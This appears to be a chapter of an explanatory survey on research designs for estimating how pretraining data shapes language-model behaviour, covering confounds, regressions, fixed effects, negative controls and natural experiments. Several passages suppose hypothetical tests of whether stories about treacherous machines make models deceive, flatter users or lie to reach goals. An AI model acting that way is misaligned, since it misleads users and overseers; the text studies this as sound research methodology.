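Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how large one of these confounds can be. They tested 56 base models from many families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. A researcher could have attributed these gains to many different features of the newer corpora.

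They suspected that newer models had been trained more on this kind of task, because developers had begun adding instructions and question-answer pairs to pretraining data. So they fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point. When they fine-tuned only older models on this data, they recreated gaps of about the original size.

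Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained on very different corpora. Before the extra training on practice questions, every Pythia model scored no better than chance, and Qwen looked like the best family. Afterwards, scores in all three families rose with compute in much the same way. Practice questions in a pretraining corpus are part of its content, so the original gap was probably a real effect of pretraining data. But a researcher who attributed the gap to, say, Qwen's choice of web pages would have been wrong about which data caused it.

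Fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before comparing them has limits. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) argues that, on reasoning tasks, the comparison depends heavily on which practice data the researcher chooses. The method also works better for comparing abilities than dispositions. For example, fine-tuning models on examples of how to respond to false statements would teach them the behaviour the researcher wanted to compare.

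### A regression across 92 models

With many models, a researcher can try to separate the effects of their differences statistically. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (*Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, 2025) built a database for this purpose of 92 models with up to 110 billion parameters, most of them released between 2019 and 2024. They included only base models that were dense, decoder-only transformers and whose numbers of parameters and training tokens were known.

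For each model, they recorded three kinds of features:

- architectural choices, such as the number of parameters, the width of the network and how it encodes the position of a word
- documented facts about the data, namely the number of tokens, the share of English, and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text
- properties of 5,000 to 10,000 texts that the model generated from an empty prompt, such as how many resembled web pages and how often they contained question words

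Few developers release their corpora, so the generated texts were used in place of the missing documentation. To check whether this works, Liu and colleagues compared generated texts with samples of the training data for models trained on three public corpora. The correlation between the two was 0.92 for the share of web text but only 0.37 for the share of books.

They then trained a predictor built from decision trees for each of 12 benchmarks. Each predictor started with only the numbers of parameters and tokens. They added whichever feature most reduced the error on language models it had not been trained on, and stopped when no feature helped noticeably. The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 per cent. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points.

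They used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features behind it, to see which features mattered. The share of code in the training data stood out. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 per cent code tended to do better on a programming test and worse on language tasks, and 15 to 25 per cent seemed to balance the two. Models whose generated texts looked more like web pages did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Architectural choices unrelated to size mattered less. Among those with reasonably precise estimates, the largest estimated advantage was 3.4 points after a correction for publication bias.

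Liu and colleagues describe these findings as observational and say that causal claims need experiments. SHAP values explain the predictor's output, and a feature can improve predictions because it correlates with some other factor that affects performance. The TruthfulQA result is also only indirect evidence about the corpus, because it links the text a model generates to the answers the same model gives. Selection is another problem, since developers tend to release models that do well. A model trained on an unpromising corpus may appear in the database only because something else about it was unusually good.

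They did train small models, with 460 million parameters, on different mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. As the share of code rose from 10 to 25 per cent, prediction error fell from 1.53 to 1.33 on the programming test and rose from 3.41 to 3.43 on Lambada. This is causal evidence that replacing some natural language with code involves a trade-off, at least for small models early in training. The evidence about web text was much weaker. As its share rose from 30 to 90 per cent, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9 to 28.0 per cent, a difference of about seven questions out of 817, and a second measure was best at 50 per cent.

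### Features that move together

Collinearity means that features vary together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. If newer corpora contain more code, pass through stricter quality filters and include more practice questions, then models with a lot of code will mostly be new and heavily filtered too. In an ordinary linear regression, the variance of the estimated effect of code is

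σ² / [n × Var(X) × (1 − R²)]

where n is the number of models, σ² is the variation in scores that the regression leaves unexplained, X is the share of code, and R² is how much of the variation in X the other features predict. If they predict 90 per cent of it, the variance is ten times what it would be if code varied independently, and it would take ten times as many models to make up for that.

Leaving out the correlated features does not help, because the estimated effect of the share of code then includes their effects. Liu and colleagues did not include release date as a feature, although they acknowledge that trends in data and architecture probably changed over time. Newer models had advantages of 7 and 19 points in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, which suggests how large an effect a feature could appear to have just because it became more common over the years.

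Decision trees do not remove the problem of correlated features. If code and quality filtering predict scores about equally well, the predictor may use either. Once it has used one, the other adds little to the prediction, so a feature missing from the final list may still affect the scores.

### Why 92 models are not 92 corpora

Seventeen of the 92 models are from the Pythia suite, which was trained on the Pile. Another six are GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B and four of Meta's OPT models, which Biderman and colleagues also list as trained on the Pile. So at least a quarter of the models in the database were trained on all or part of the Pile. Together they provide a lot of information about the effect of model size, but they are close to a single observation of the effect of the Pile.

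A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n models fall into groups of m that share a corpus, and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of scores in the same group, the effective sample for a property of the corpus is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A study might compare 90 models trained on 15 corpora, six per corpus. If the correlation ρ between results from models trained on the same corpus is 0.8, the 90 models provide about as much information as 18 independent models. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 15, the number of corpora.

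Ignoring shared corpora makes results look more certain than they are. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this by treating each model family as one group when calculating standard errors. Liu and colleagues calculated their p-values by repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds, so very small values, such as 10⁻²² for Lambada, show that the extra features reliably improve predictions for these 92 models, but not that the same pattern would hold for a new set of corpora. Tests on held-out models can also make the method look more accurate than it is if a held-out Pythia model is predicted using other Pythia models in the training set.

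### Comparing models within a family

Some developers train a family of models of several sizes on one mixture. Comparing members of the same family removes whatever they share, including the corpus, the tokenizer and usually most of the architecture. In a regression, family fixed effects do the same for many families at once:

Y = a_f + b × size + error

Each family f gets its own baseline a_f, so only differences between its members contribute to the estimate of b.

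In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied how well mathematical ability carries over between languages by comparing instruction-tuned models of different sizes from families such as OLMo, Qwen, Gemma, EuroLLM and Apertus. Native speakers translated 100 templates for school maths problems into 15 languages, and the researchers generated 20 versions of each translated template, or 30,000 problems in total. Their regression included model size, the number of web pages in each language and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English.

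Model size had the largest effect. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. Larger models also had a smaller performance gap between languages with many web pages and languages with few. Because the model families span several sizes, differences between their corpora are less likely to explain these results.

Enevoldsen and colleagues used random effects for families instead of fixed effects. Random effects treat each family's baseline as a draw from one distribution and, unlike fixed effects, assume that the baselines are unrelated to the other features. If families with larger models also had better corpora, the estimated effect of size could include some of the effect of the corpora.

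Neither method guarantees that models in a family differ only in size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list 12 trillion training tokens for the smallest Qwen2 model and 7 trillion for the next two sizes. Pythia avoids this problem because all its models were trained on the same text.

Family fixed effects also remove the effect of any content that all members of a family were trained on. Comparing sizes within a family can therefore show only how models of different sizes respond to the same mixture. To learn how a different mixture would change behaviour, the researcher has to compare families, with all the confounds that involves.

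The results for models with documented corpora show how misleading that can be. The table gives the share of English in each corpus and the average gap, in percentage points, between a family's performance in English and in other languages:

| Family | English in pretraining | Gap in favour of English |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 40% | −20.7 |
| EuroLLM | 50% | 7.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 90% | 25.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 90% | 41.7 |

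The gap seems to grow with the share of English, although OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have the same share and their gaps differ by almost 17 points. The largest Apertus model solved only 23 per cent of the problems in English, compared with the 75 per cent expected from its size and the language's features, so Apertus's negative gap is partly due to unexpectedly poor performance in English. Enevoldsen and colleagues draw no conclusion about corpora from these families, because they also differ in post-training and age.

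Fixed effects can help isolate the effect of content when content varies within a model family, as it does between the two versions of Pythia. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing near-duplicates. However, deduplication shrank the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so models went through it about one and a half times to reach the same 300 billion. The comparison therefore replaced duplicates with additional passes over the remaining text. DataDecide and PolyPythias remove most of these confounds by design.

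### Negative-control behaviours

A negative control is a behaviour that the suspected confounders would affect but the content should not. If two models differ on this control as well as on the behaviour of interest, something other than the content is probably contributing to the differences.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a comparison that serves this purpose. They tested the same questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw all four answers and picked one. In the "cloze" version, it saw only the question, and the researchers took the answer to which it gave the highest probability. If newer models knew more, they should have done better in both formats. The advantages of newer models, in percentage points, were:

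| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ARC (school science) | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.4 | 1.2 |

The newer models' advantage almost disappeared when the format changed, which is good evidence that they were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. This result also counts against leaked test questions as the main explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in either format.

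The same approach could test a claim about harmful behaviour. Suppose a model trained on more stories about treacherous machines picks the harmful option 9 percentage points more often than a second model. As a control, the researcher could ask both models to choose between harmless options in the same layout. If the first model picks the option in the harmful one's usual position 8 points more often than the second, a preference for that position probably explains most of the original gap.

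If two models score the same on a control behaviour, this is evidence only against confounders that would have affected it. Equal arithmetic scores, for example, would be little evidence about whether the models had different post-training on refusing harmful requests. Subtracting the difference on the control from the difference on the behaviour being studied requires a stronger assumption, that the confounders affect both behaviours by the same amount.

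### Similar phases on different corpora

An explanation that cites one corpus also needs to account for models trained on others. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had three different architectures, and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages. For tens of thousands of words in context, the study compared the probability each model gave the word with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to that of its context.

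All the models went through similar phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed the frequency of single words. Then word frequency mattered less and the preceding words mattered more, until the balance between the two settled. At the peak of the first phase, the three predictors accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. Calculating word frequencies from the corpus that a model had not been trained on hardly changed the pattern.

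If a behaviour appears at a similar point in models trained on either corpus, it cannot depend on a feature found only in the Pile. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction task itself may be the main influence on these phases. Content that both corpora share could still matter, since both are largely English text with similar word frequencies. The study covers only the probabilities of ordinary words, and in the largest models the predictors eventually left up to half of the variation unexplained. Corpora could therefore still affect rarer behaviours such as deception.

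The phases also complicate comparisons between checkpoints. Different models reached them at different training steps, so two checkpoints with equal amounts of training can differ because one has reached a later phase.

### What developers disclose

Researchers need to know what the corpora contain to make these comparisons. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. On average, a release met 8.9 criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for disclosing the size of the training data, but only three did so for its mix of subject areas or sources, and two for its mix of languages. None fully met the criterion for disclosing overlap between training data and tests.

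Among the 27 releases that provide a model's weights but little access to its training data and code, none met the criterion for the mix of subject areas, though the criteria are strict and give no credit for partial disclosure. A regression on such models has to rely on rough percentages or on substitutes such as generated text.

Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown. If developers disclose less as models improve, the models with usable documentation will tend to be older and weaker, which adds another confound.

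A researcher studying content as specific as stories about treacherous machines would have to search the corpus itself, not just read a general breakdown of it. In Islam and Zaman's sample, only the 14 releases with substantial access to training data and code are candidates for this. They come from ten families, at least two of which, Pythia and GPT-NeoX, were trained on the same corpus, the Pile.

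## Natural experiments: training order, accidental inclusion and dated snapshots

Comparisons of released models are weak evidence because the developer who picks a corpus also picks everything else about the model. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using differences in the content or timing of training data that the developer did not choose. For example, the step at which a model reaches a given passage depends on a random shuffle, the books in one well-known collection depended on what a pirate library tended to collect, and a web crawl can cover only events that happened before it. Nobody arranged these differences to test how models behave, so researchers have to argue that the assignment was close to random, whereas inserting documents at random would guarantee it.

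### Shuffled training order in Pythia

Developers usually shuffle a corpus before pretraining, so chance decides whether a passage comes at step 10,000 or step 90,000. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this random order to measure memorisation in Pythia. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict it. The model also gets better at predicting text in general during training, so a before-and-after comparison alone would overstate this effect. The study therefore subtracts the improvement on passages the model never trained on. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

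Let g stand for a batch of training passages, b for the last checkpoint before the model trains on it, and c for a later checkpoint. Write L_c(g) for the model's average loss, or prediction error, on the batch at checkpoint c, and L_c(∞) for its average loss on validation passages, which the developers kept out of training. The estimate is

[L_b(g) − L_c(g)] − [L_b(∞) − L_c(∞)]

Suppose the loss on the batch the model has just trained on falls from 2.60 to 2.50, while the loss on the validation passages, which it has not trained on, falls from 2.62 to 2.58. The drops are 0.10 and 0.04, so the estimate of memorisation is the difference, 0.06. Because both losses come from the same run, the estimate describes that particular model rather than an average over seeds.

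The calculation gives a causal effect only under the parallel trends assumption, which is that without training on the batch, the model's loss on those passages would have changed, on average, by the same amount as its loss on the validation passages. Nobody can observe that change, but shuffling makes the assumption plausible because it makes each batch a random sample of the corpus. The batch's passages should therefore be no easier or harder to improve on than other samples of the same text.

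With perfect shuffling and a validation set from the same source, a researcher could skip the first checkpoint and compare the two losses after training. Difference-in-differences works under weaker assumptions. For example, developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set, which can make one set easier to predict than the other from the start. Subtracting the earlier losses removes this gap if it is constant. Under mild conditions, it also makes the estimate more precise.

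The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that a passage has no effect before the model trains on it. This is safe on the first pass through the corpus, because a batch cannot change earlier weights, but by the second pass the model has already trained on every passage. The study used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. These models begin a second pass, so the study based its main results on the first 95,000 steps, which is roughly one pass.

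The researchers sampled 100 passages from every thousand batches, 14,300 in all, and 2,000 validation passages. They measured how well Pythia models of six sizes predicted each passage at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest showed no lasting memorisation. In the others, memorisation faded at first and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had trained on a passage. By the end of the first pass through the training data, the effects of many batches were too small to detect, and the most recent batches had the strongest effects.

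The immediate effect of a batch was generally larger early in training than late. It followed the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, and was stronger after the rate finished its initial rise at about step 1,500 than before. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* suggests that a high learning rate increases a batch's immediate effect but also overwrites more of the effects of earlier batches. If so, developers who want to train a model on some text without it memorising that text should put it early in training. Biderman and colleagues had found no relation between a passage's position in training and its memorisation in the same suite of models. The paper attributes its different result to differences in measures and statistical methods.

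Random order lets us attribute the effect to a passage's position, but it doesn't explain why position matters. All the models used a schedule that lowers the learning rate during training, so later passages always coincide with both a lower learning rate and a more developed model. Separating these two factors would require runs with different schedules.

The estimates are also coarse. Pythia's developers saved regular checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so the study treats all the passages between two checkpoints as if the model saw them at once. By the later checkpoint, an average of about 500 steps had passed since the model trained on them, and some of the immediate effect had probably faded. Speck and Shepard could detect more of this effect because they measured it fifty steps after inserting single passages. With only 100 passages for each thousand batches, failing to detect an effect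 at the end of the pass is weak evidence that the model had completely forgotten them.

Small models can partly stand in for large ones. The pattern of memorisation across batches and checkpoints in the 410-million-parameter model correlated at 0.80 with the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model, but the correlation was only 0.24 for the 70-million-parameter model.

### Why training order says little about dispositions

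The design works because loss is measured separately for each passage, so at any checkpoint, passages the model has trained on can be compared with passages it hasn't. The method identifies only the average effect for passages that entered training together, since a single passage has no exact counterpart in the validation set. But a disposition, such as a readiness to deceive, is a property of the whole model, so each checkpoint has only one rate of deception and no part of the model that missed the batch to serve as a control.

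The subtraction also removes any change in how the model treats text in general, which a researcher interested in dispositions would most want to keep. Suppose that training on a batch of stories improves the model's predictions by 0.06 on those stories and by 0.01 on all other text, because the model has learned something general from them. The validation passages also improve by 0.01, so the estimate is 0.05. That is the right answer for a study of memorisation, but it leaves out the general improvement.

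A researcher might try to avoid this by relating the change in a behaviour between two checkpoints to the amount of relevant content between them. Shuffling makes this difficult because it spreads that content almost evenly across training. About 1,024,000 sequences separate consecutive regular Pythia checkpoints. If 0.03 per cent of them mentioned rogue AI, each interval would contain about 307 such sequences, and chance would typically change that number by only about 18, or 6 per cent. The researcher would have to detect any effect from that variation.

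### Books3 and the year of publication

Books rarely end up in a training corpus by pure accident. Pirated books tend to be the ones that readers also review, quote and summarise online, so a model could do well on them without their full text. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, therefore looked for variation in access that had little to do with the books themselves.

They found it in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 books that Shawn Presser put together for training language models. Presser took the books from Bibliotik, a "shadow library" of pirated e-books. Books3 covers some publication years much better than others. Almost 14 per cent of its books date from 2013 and 2014, and the numbers drop sharply after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj think Bibliotik was probably most active in the years that Books3 covers best.

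Jia and Nagaraj measured what a model had learned from a book using name cloze, a test other researchers had devised to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. For each book, they took up to 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained exactly one name, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the answer is "Grover". The prompt doesn't mention the book. People score about zero on tests like this, while the six models tested averaged between 4 and 16 per cent. The sample had 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3.

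A direct comparison of books inside and outside Books3 would mix the effect of the full text with the effect of popularity. So Jia and Nagaraj used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument, Z, is the share of all Books3 titles that came out in the same year as the book in question. With X for whether the book is in Books3 and Y for the model's accuracy on it, the basic estimate is

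Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The idea is easier to see with two groups of years. Suppose 80 per cent of the books from well-covered years are in Books3, compared with 30 per cent of those from poorly covered years, and a model's accuracy is 12.5 per cent on the first group and 11.5 per cent on the second. A difference of 50 points in inclusion goes with a difference of 1 point in accuracy. If inclusion is the only reason for the difference in accuracy, including a book must raise accuracy on it by 2 points.

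The instrument did predict inclusion. For each extra percentage point of Books3 that came from a given year, a book from that year was 7.7 points more likely to be in the collection. The estimated effects on accuracy were:

| Model | Average accuracy | Effect of inclusion (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.84 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.31 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
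| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Jia and Nagaraj also give these effects relative to average accuracy, as 21 to 23 per cent for the two OpenAI models and 7 to 9 per cent for the next three. Meta probably trained both Llama models on similar data, so the lack of an effect in the smaller one suggests that this kind of recall depends on model size, as it did in Pythia.

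### Does publication year work only through Books3?

The estimates depend on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that a book's year of publication affects accuracy only through inclusion in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj argue that once popularity and quality are taken into account, there is no reason other than Books3 for a model to find a book from 2018 easier than one from 2022. Controlling for the number of Goodreads reviews and ratings, and for the average rating, barely changed the results.

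The publication year could also bias the estimate in other ways. Old classics come from years with a tiny share of Books3, but many websites carry their full text because the copyright has expired, which would make the estimate too low. Books from 2022 and 2023 also come from poorly covered years, but the web had little time to discuss them before developers collected their data, which would make the estimate too high. Other pirate collections may have peaked in the same years as Bibliotik, in which case a developer who used one of them instead of Books3 would produce much the same result. Among the developers of the tested models, only Meta had confirmed using Books3. The "Books3 effect" is therefore better understood as the effect of pirated copies from that period.

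One of Jia and Nagaraj's own checks gives a reason to doubt the exclusion restriction. They compared accuracy directly between books from 2011 to 2020 and all the others, without using the instrument. If the year matters only through inclusion, and inclusion has the same effect on every book, this gap should be smaller than the effect of inclusion, because many books from that decade are missing from Books3 and many from other years are in it. Instead, the gap was larger for all six models. It was 3.09 points for Llama 3.1 70B, more than twice the instrumented estimate, and 1.08 points for Llama 3.1 8B, where the instrumented estimate was close to zero. Jia and Nagaraj treat the two sets of results as consistent. The mismatch suggests that books from that decade were also easier for some other reason, though it doesn't prove that the exclusion restriction fails, because the two calculations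 weight books differently.

The results by popularity support the same conclusion. The estimated effect was larger for books with few reviews, which makes sense if models can learn about famous books from summaries and quotations. But the effect was negative for books with more than 1,000 reviews, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. It is hard to see why training on a book's text would make a model worse at recalling names from it. The classics could explain the result, since the most popular books from poorly covered years may include many that models were trained on in full from other sources.

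Jia and Nagaraj's standard errors are probably too small. They allow for uneven variation between books, but not for influences shared by all the books published in one year, much as a shared corpus affects all the models in a family. This dependence matters because the instrument has a single value for each year, and the 12,916 books cover far fewer publication years.

The choice of books could also bias the estimate. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book, including those outside Books3, to write the test questions, and they downloaded it from LibGen, another shadow library. All the comparison books were therefore available on LibGen. If a developer also trained on LibGen, its training data would include both groups, and the estimate would understate how much full text helps.

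### What the name-cloze test measures

Even a valid instrument would not settle what the accuracy scores mean. Jia and Nagaraj describe their result as an effect on the "performance" of language models and connect it with disputes over copyright and the price of training data. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that the test measures memorisation. Researchers had used the same test to show which books models had memorised, and he doesn't think renaming it makes it a test of performance. Filling in a hidden name is very close to the pretraining task, so scores depend strongly on whether the model has trained on that particular text. They provide little evidence of whether it can summarise, reason or follow instructions. Sag adds that even a perfect instrument would only isolate the effect of Books3 on name-cloze scores.

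He is right about this, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. He objects to how the outcome is described, but accepts that access to Books3 has a measurable effect on recall. Finding out whether a developer trained on certain books requires a test that responds to exposure, as this one does. But a gain of two or three points in guessing names is almost no evidence of how much pirated books improve a model as a product.

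Jia and Nagaraj suggest adding tasks such as summary and critical analysis of each book, which would answer part of the objection. But these tasks would still measure only effects tied to particular books. If the stories in Books3 made a model a better writer in general, or a more devious one, the change would also appear when the model dealt with books outside the collection, so comparing the two groups of books would miss it. Experiments with shuffled passages have the same limit. A model that definitely had no access to Books3 or similar collections would at least provide a useful negative control, because the instrument should have no effect on its accuracy.

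### Corpora cut at different dates

To study a behaviour of a whole model, a researcher needs to compare models trained on different content, and dated snapshots of the web are one way to produce them. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web, and many pretraining corpora consist mainly of its text. A researcher could cut such a corpus at two dates, train a model on each version with the same settings, and look for the effect of content that appeared between the dates. Chatbot transcripts are an obvious candidate for such a test, since they became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Šekrst found chatbot phrases in Dolma that the older Pile lacks.

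The simple difference between the two models would include everything else that changed on the web. Difference-in-differences can help here as well, with a negative-control behaviour, B, alongside the behaviour of interest, A:

[A(late) − A(early)] − [B(late) − B(early)]

Suppose the early version of a base model describes itself as an AI on 4 per cent of prompts and the late version does so on 19 per cent, while the share on which it describes itself as a doctor or a teacher rises from 6 to 9 per cent. The estimated effect of the transcripts is then 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points.

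Parallel trends here means that without the transcripts, both behaviours would have changed by the same amount. No random shuffle of the data justifies this assumption, but a researcher can test it indirectly by training models on several earlier snapshots. If the two behaviours rose and fell together from 2018 to 2022 and separated only afterwards, the assumption becomes more believable. If they were already diverging, the later gap may simply continue that trend. With only one early corpus and one late one, the researcher can't distinguish an effect of the transcripts from any other change that affected only the first behaviour, however many seeds they train on each.

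### How much the web changes from year to year

Changes in web text over time are large. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three corpora made from Common Crawl data that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. In all three, later documents were longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics, the balance between parts of speech and the average meaning of the documents, as measured by text embeddings, moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. The drift within one corpus could be as large as the distance between two corpora, so an early and a late version of FineWeb-Edu may differ as much as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline do.

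Some of the drift comes from the crawler rather than the web. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts (roughly, separate websites) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. Thomas and colleagues connect this jump with Common Crawl's decision that year to start including pages within two links of the million most popular domains. Anyone who compared snapshots from 2016 and 2018 to find the effect of a 2017 event would also be comparing a narrower crawl with a wider one.

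Other content changed at the same time as the content of interest. In both of the corpora that continue past late 2022, a detector for AI-generated text gave flat results until then and sharply rising ones afterwards. Transcripts in which chatbots talk about themselves therefore spread at the same time as product descriptions, essays and news summaries written by chatbots, so comparing dates alone cannot separate the effect of text about AI from that of text by AI. The corpora's quality filters don't seem to explain the drift, because average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM stayed almost constant over the years.

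Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the drift affects models. For each corpus, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on the text of each year. Writing L(s, t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, they calculated the excess loss

L(s, t) − L(t, t)

which is the price of training on the wrong year. It was lowest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with the distance between them. Models trained on older text did worse on newer text than the other way round.

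The researchers kept the training recipe the same and changed only the year, so this is good evidence that the date of a corpus causally affects how well a model predicts text. The treatment is everything that changed between the two years, including the crawler. The steady growth of the excess loss also suggests that snapshots taken a few months before and after an event will differ less in other respects than snapshots taken years apart. But a snapshot taken soon after the event will also contain less of the new content, particularly since a crawl's date is when the crawler visited a page, so a 2023 crawl includes many pages written long before.

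### A behaviour that follows the date

A snapshot comparison is more convincing when theory predicts how large the change should be. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave base models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". A model's implied current year is the first year for which it assigns a higher probability to the present or future tense than to the past. Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years.

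These models differ in size, architecture and much else, but it is hard to see why a confounder would make their verb tenses match the dates of their corpora so closely. The evidence is weaker than 13 models would suggest, because five share a cutoff in September 2020 and five others share one in December 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. With midtraining, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of the same years and verbs in the training data shifted in the same direction. The midtraining text differed from the earlier text in more than its dates, but the counts make it plausible that the dated sentences are directly linked to the change in implied year.

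The results were different when the models were asked directly for the current year. Before post-training, the OLMo 2 models' answers varied from prompt to prompt and averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, every answer was 2023, which was also the most frequent year in those dialogues. A researcher who tested only the finished assistants could have mistakenly attributed that answer to pretraining.

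### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Some researchers have moved the cutoff back a century. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

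A hard cutoff is most useful for showing that some content isn't necessary for a behaviour, because a model can show the behaviour without having trained on that content. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on no modern text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades after 1930. With a few example programs in the prompt, talkie solved some very simple problems. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. So a model doesn't need code in its pretraining data to make a small edit like this. But all of the correct programs were one-liners or slight changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better, so pretraining on code could still matter a lot for programming ability.

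The same reasoning would apply to explanations based on modern text about AI. If a model with a 1930 cutoff flattered its users or lied to reach a goal, articles about chatbots could not be the cause, although older fiction such as *Frankenstein* still might be. If the model did neither, that would be much weaker evidence that such articles cause the behaviour, because almost everything else about its corpus would be different too, and any of those differences could be the reason.

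Levine and colleagues reduced the number of differences by training a "modern twin" of talkie. According to its release page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin has the same architecture as talkie and was trained on the same number of tokens, taken from the web corpus FineWeb. Size, architecture and computing power therefore can't explain why the twin still scored higher on average. Dropping questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

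The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from subject matter and partly from scanning, because the software that turns images of old pages into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained with the same computing power on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Comparing talkie with its twin would therefore measure the effect of transcription errors as well as the effect of twentieth-century ideas.

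The wording of a test can matter as much as its content. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, and removed the questions that depend on modern knowledge. This hardly changed the scores. Then they had a language model rewrite a set of the remaining questions in the prose of around 1800, so that baking cookies, for example, became baking biscuits at the hearth. Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

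| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3 | 36.0 |

The gap between Qwen3-4B and TypewriterLM shrank from 30 points to 14 on the rewritten questions. Some of the change may come from the selection of questions, since the rewritten set is smaller, but familiarity with modern English, rather than common sense, probably explains a large part of the original gap.

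Text from after the cutoff can leak into the training data. The finished talkie model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its developers had filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases. The later text may have come from modern introductions to old books or from documents with wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

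In Luo and colleagues' test of historical events, even the leakiest model showed knowledge of fewer than 1 per cent of the events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the models also recalled few events from before the cutoff. By the strict standard, which requires the correct year, the better of the two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM answered 6.2 per cent of the earlier questions. A model that recalls so little may have trained on modern text without the test detecting it. Luo and colleagues add that modern social values would be harder to detect than modern facts, and leaked values would matter most in a study of dispositions.

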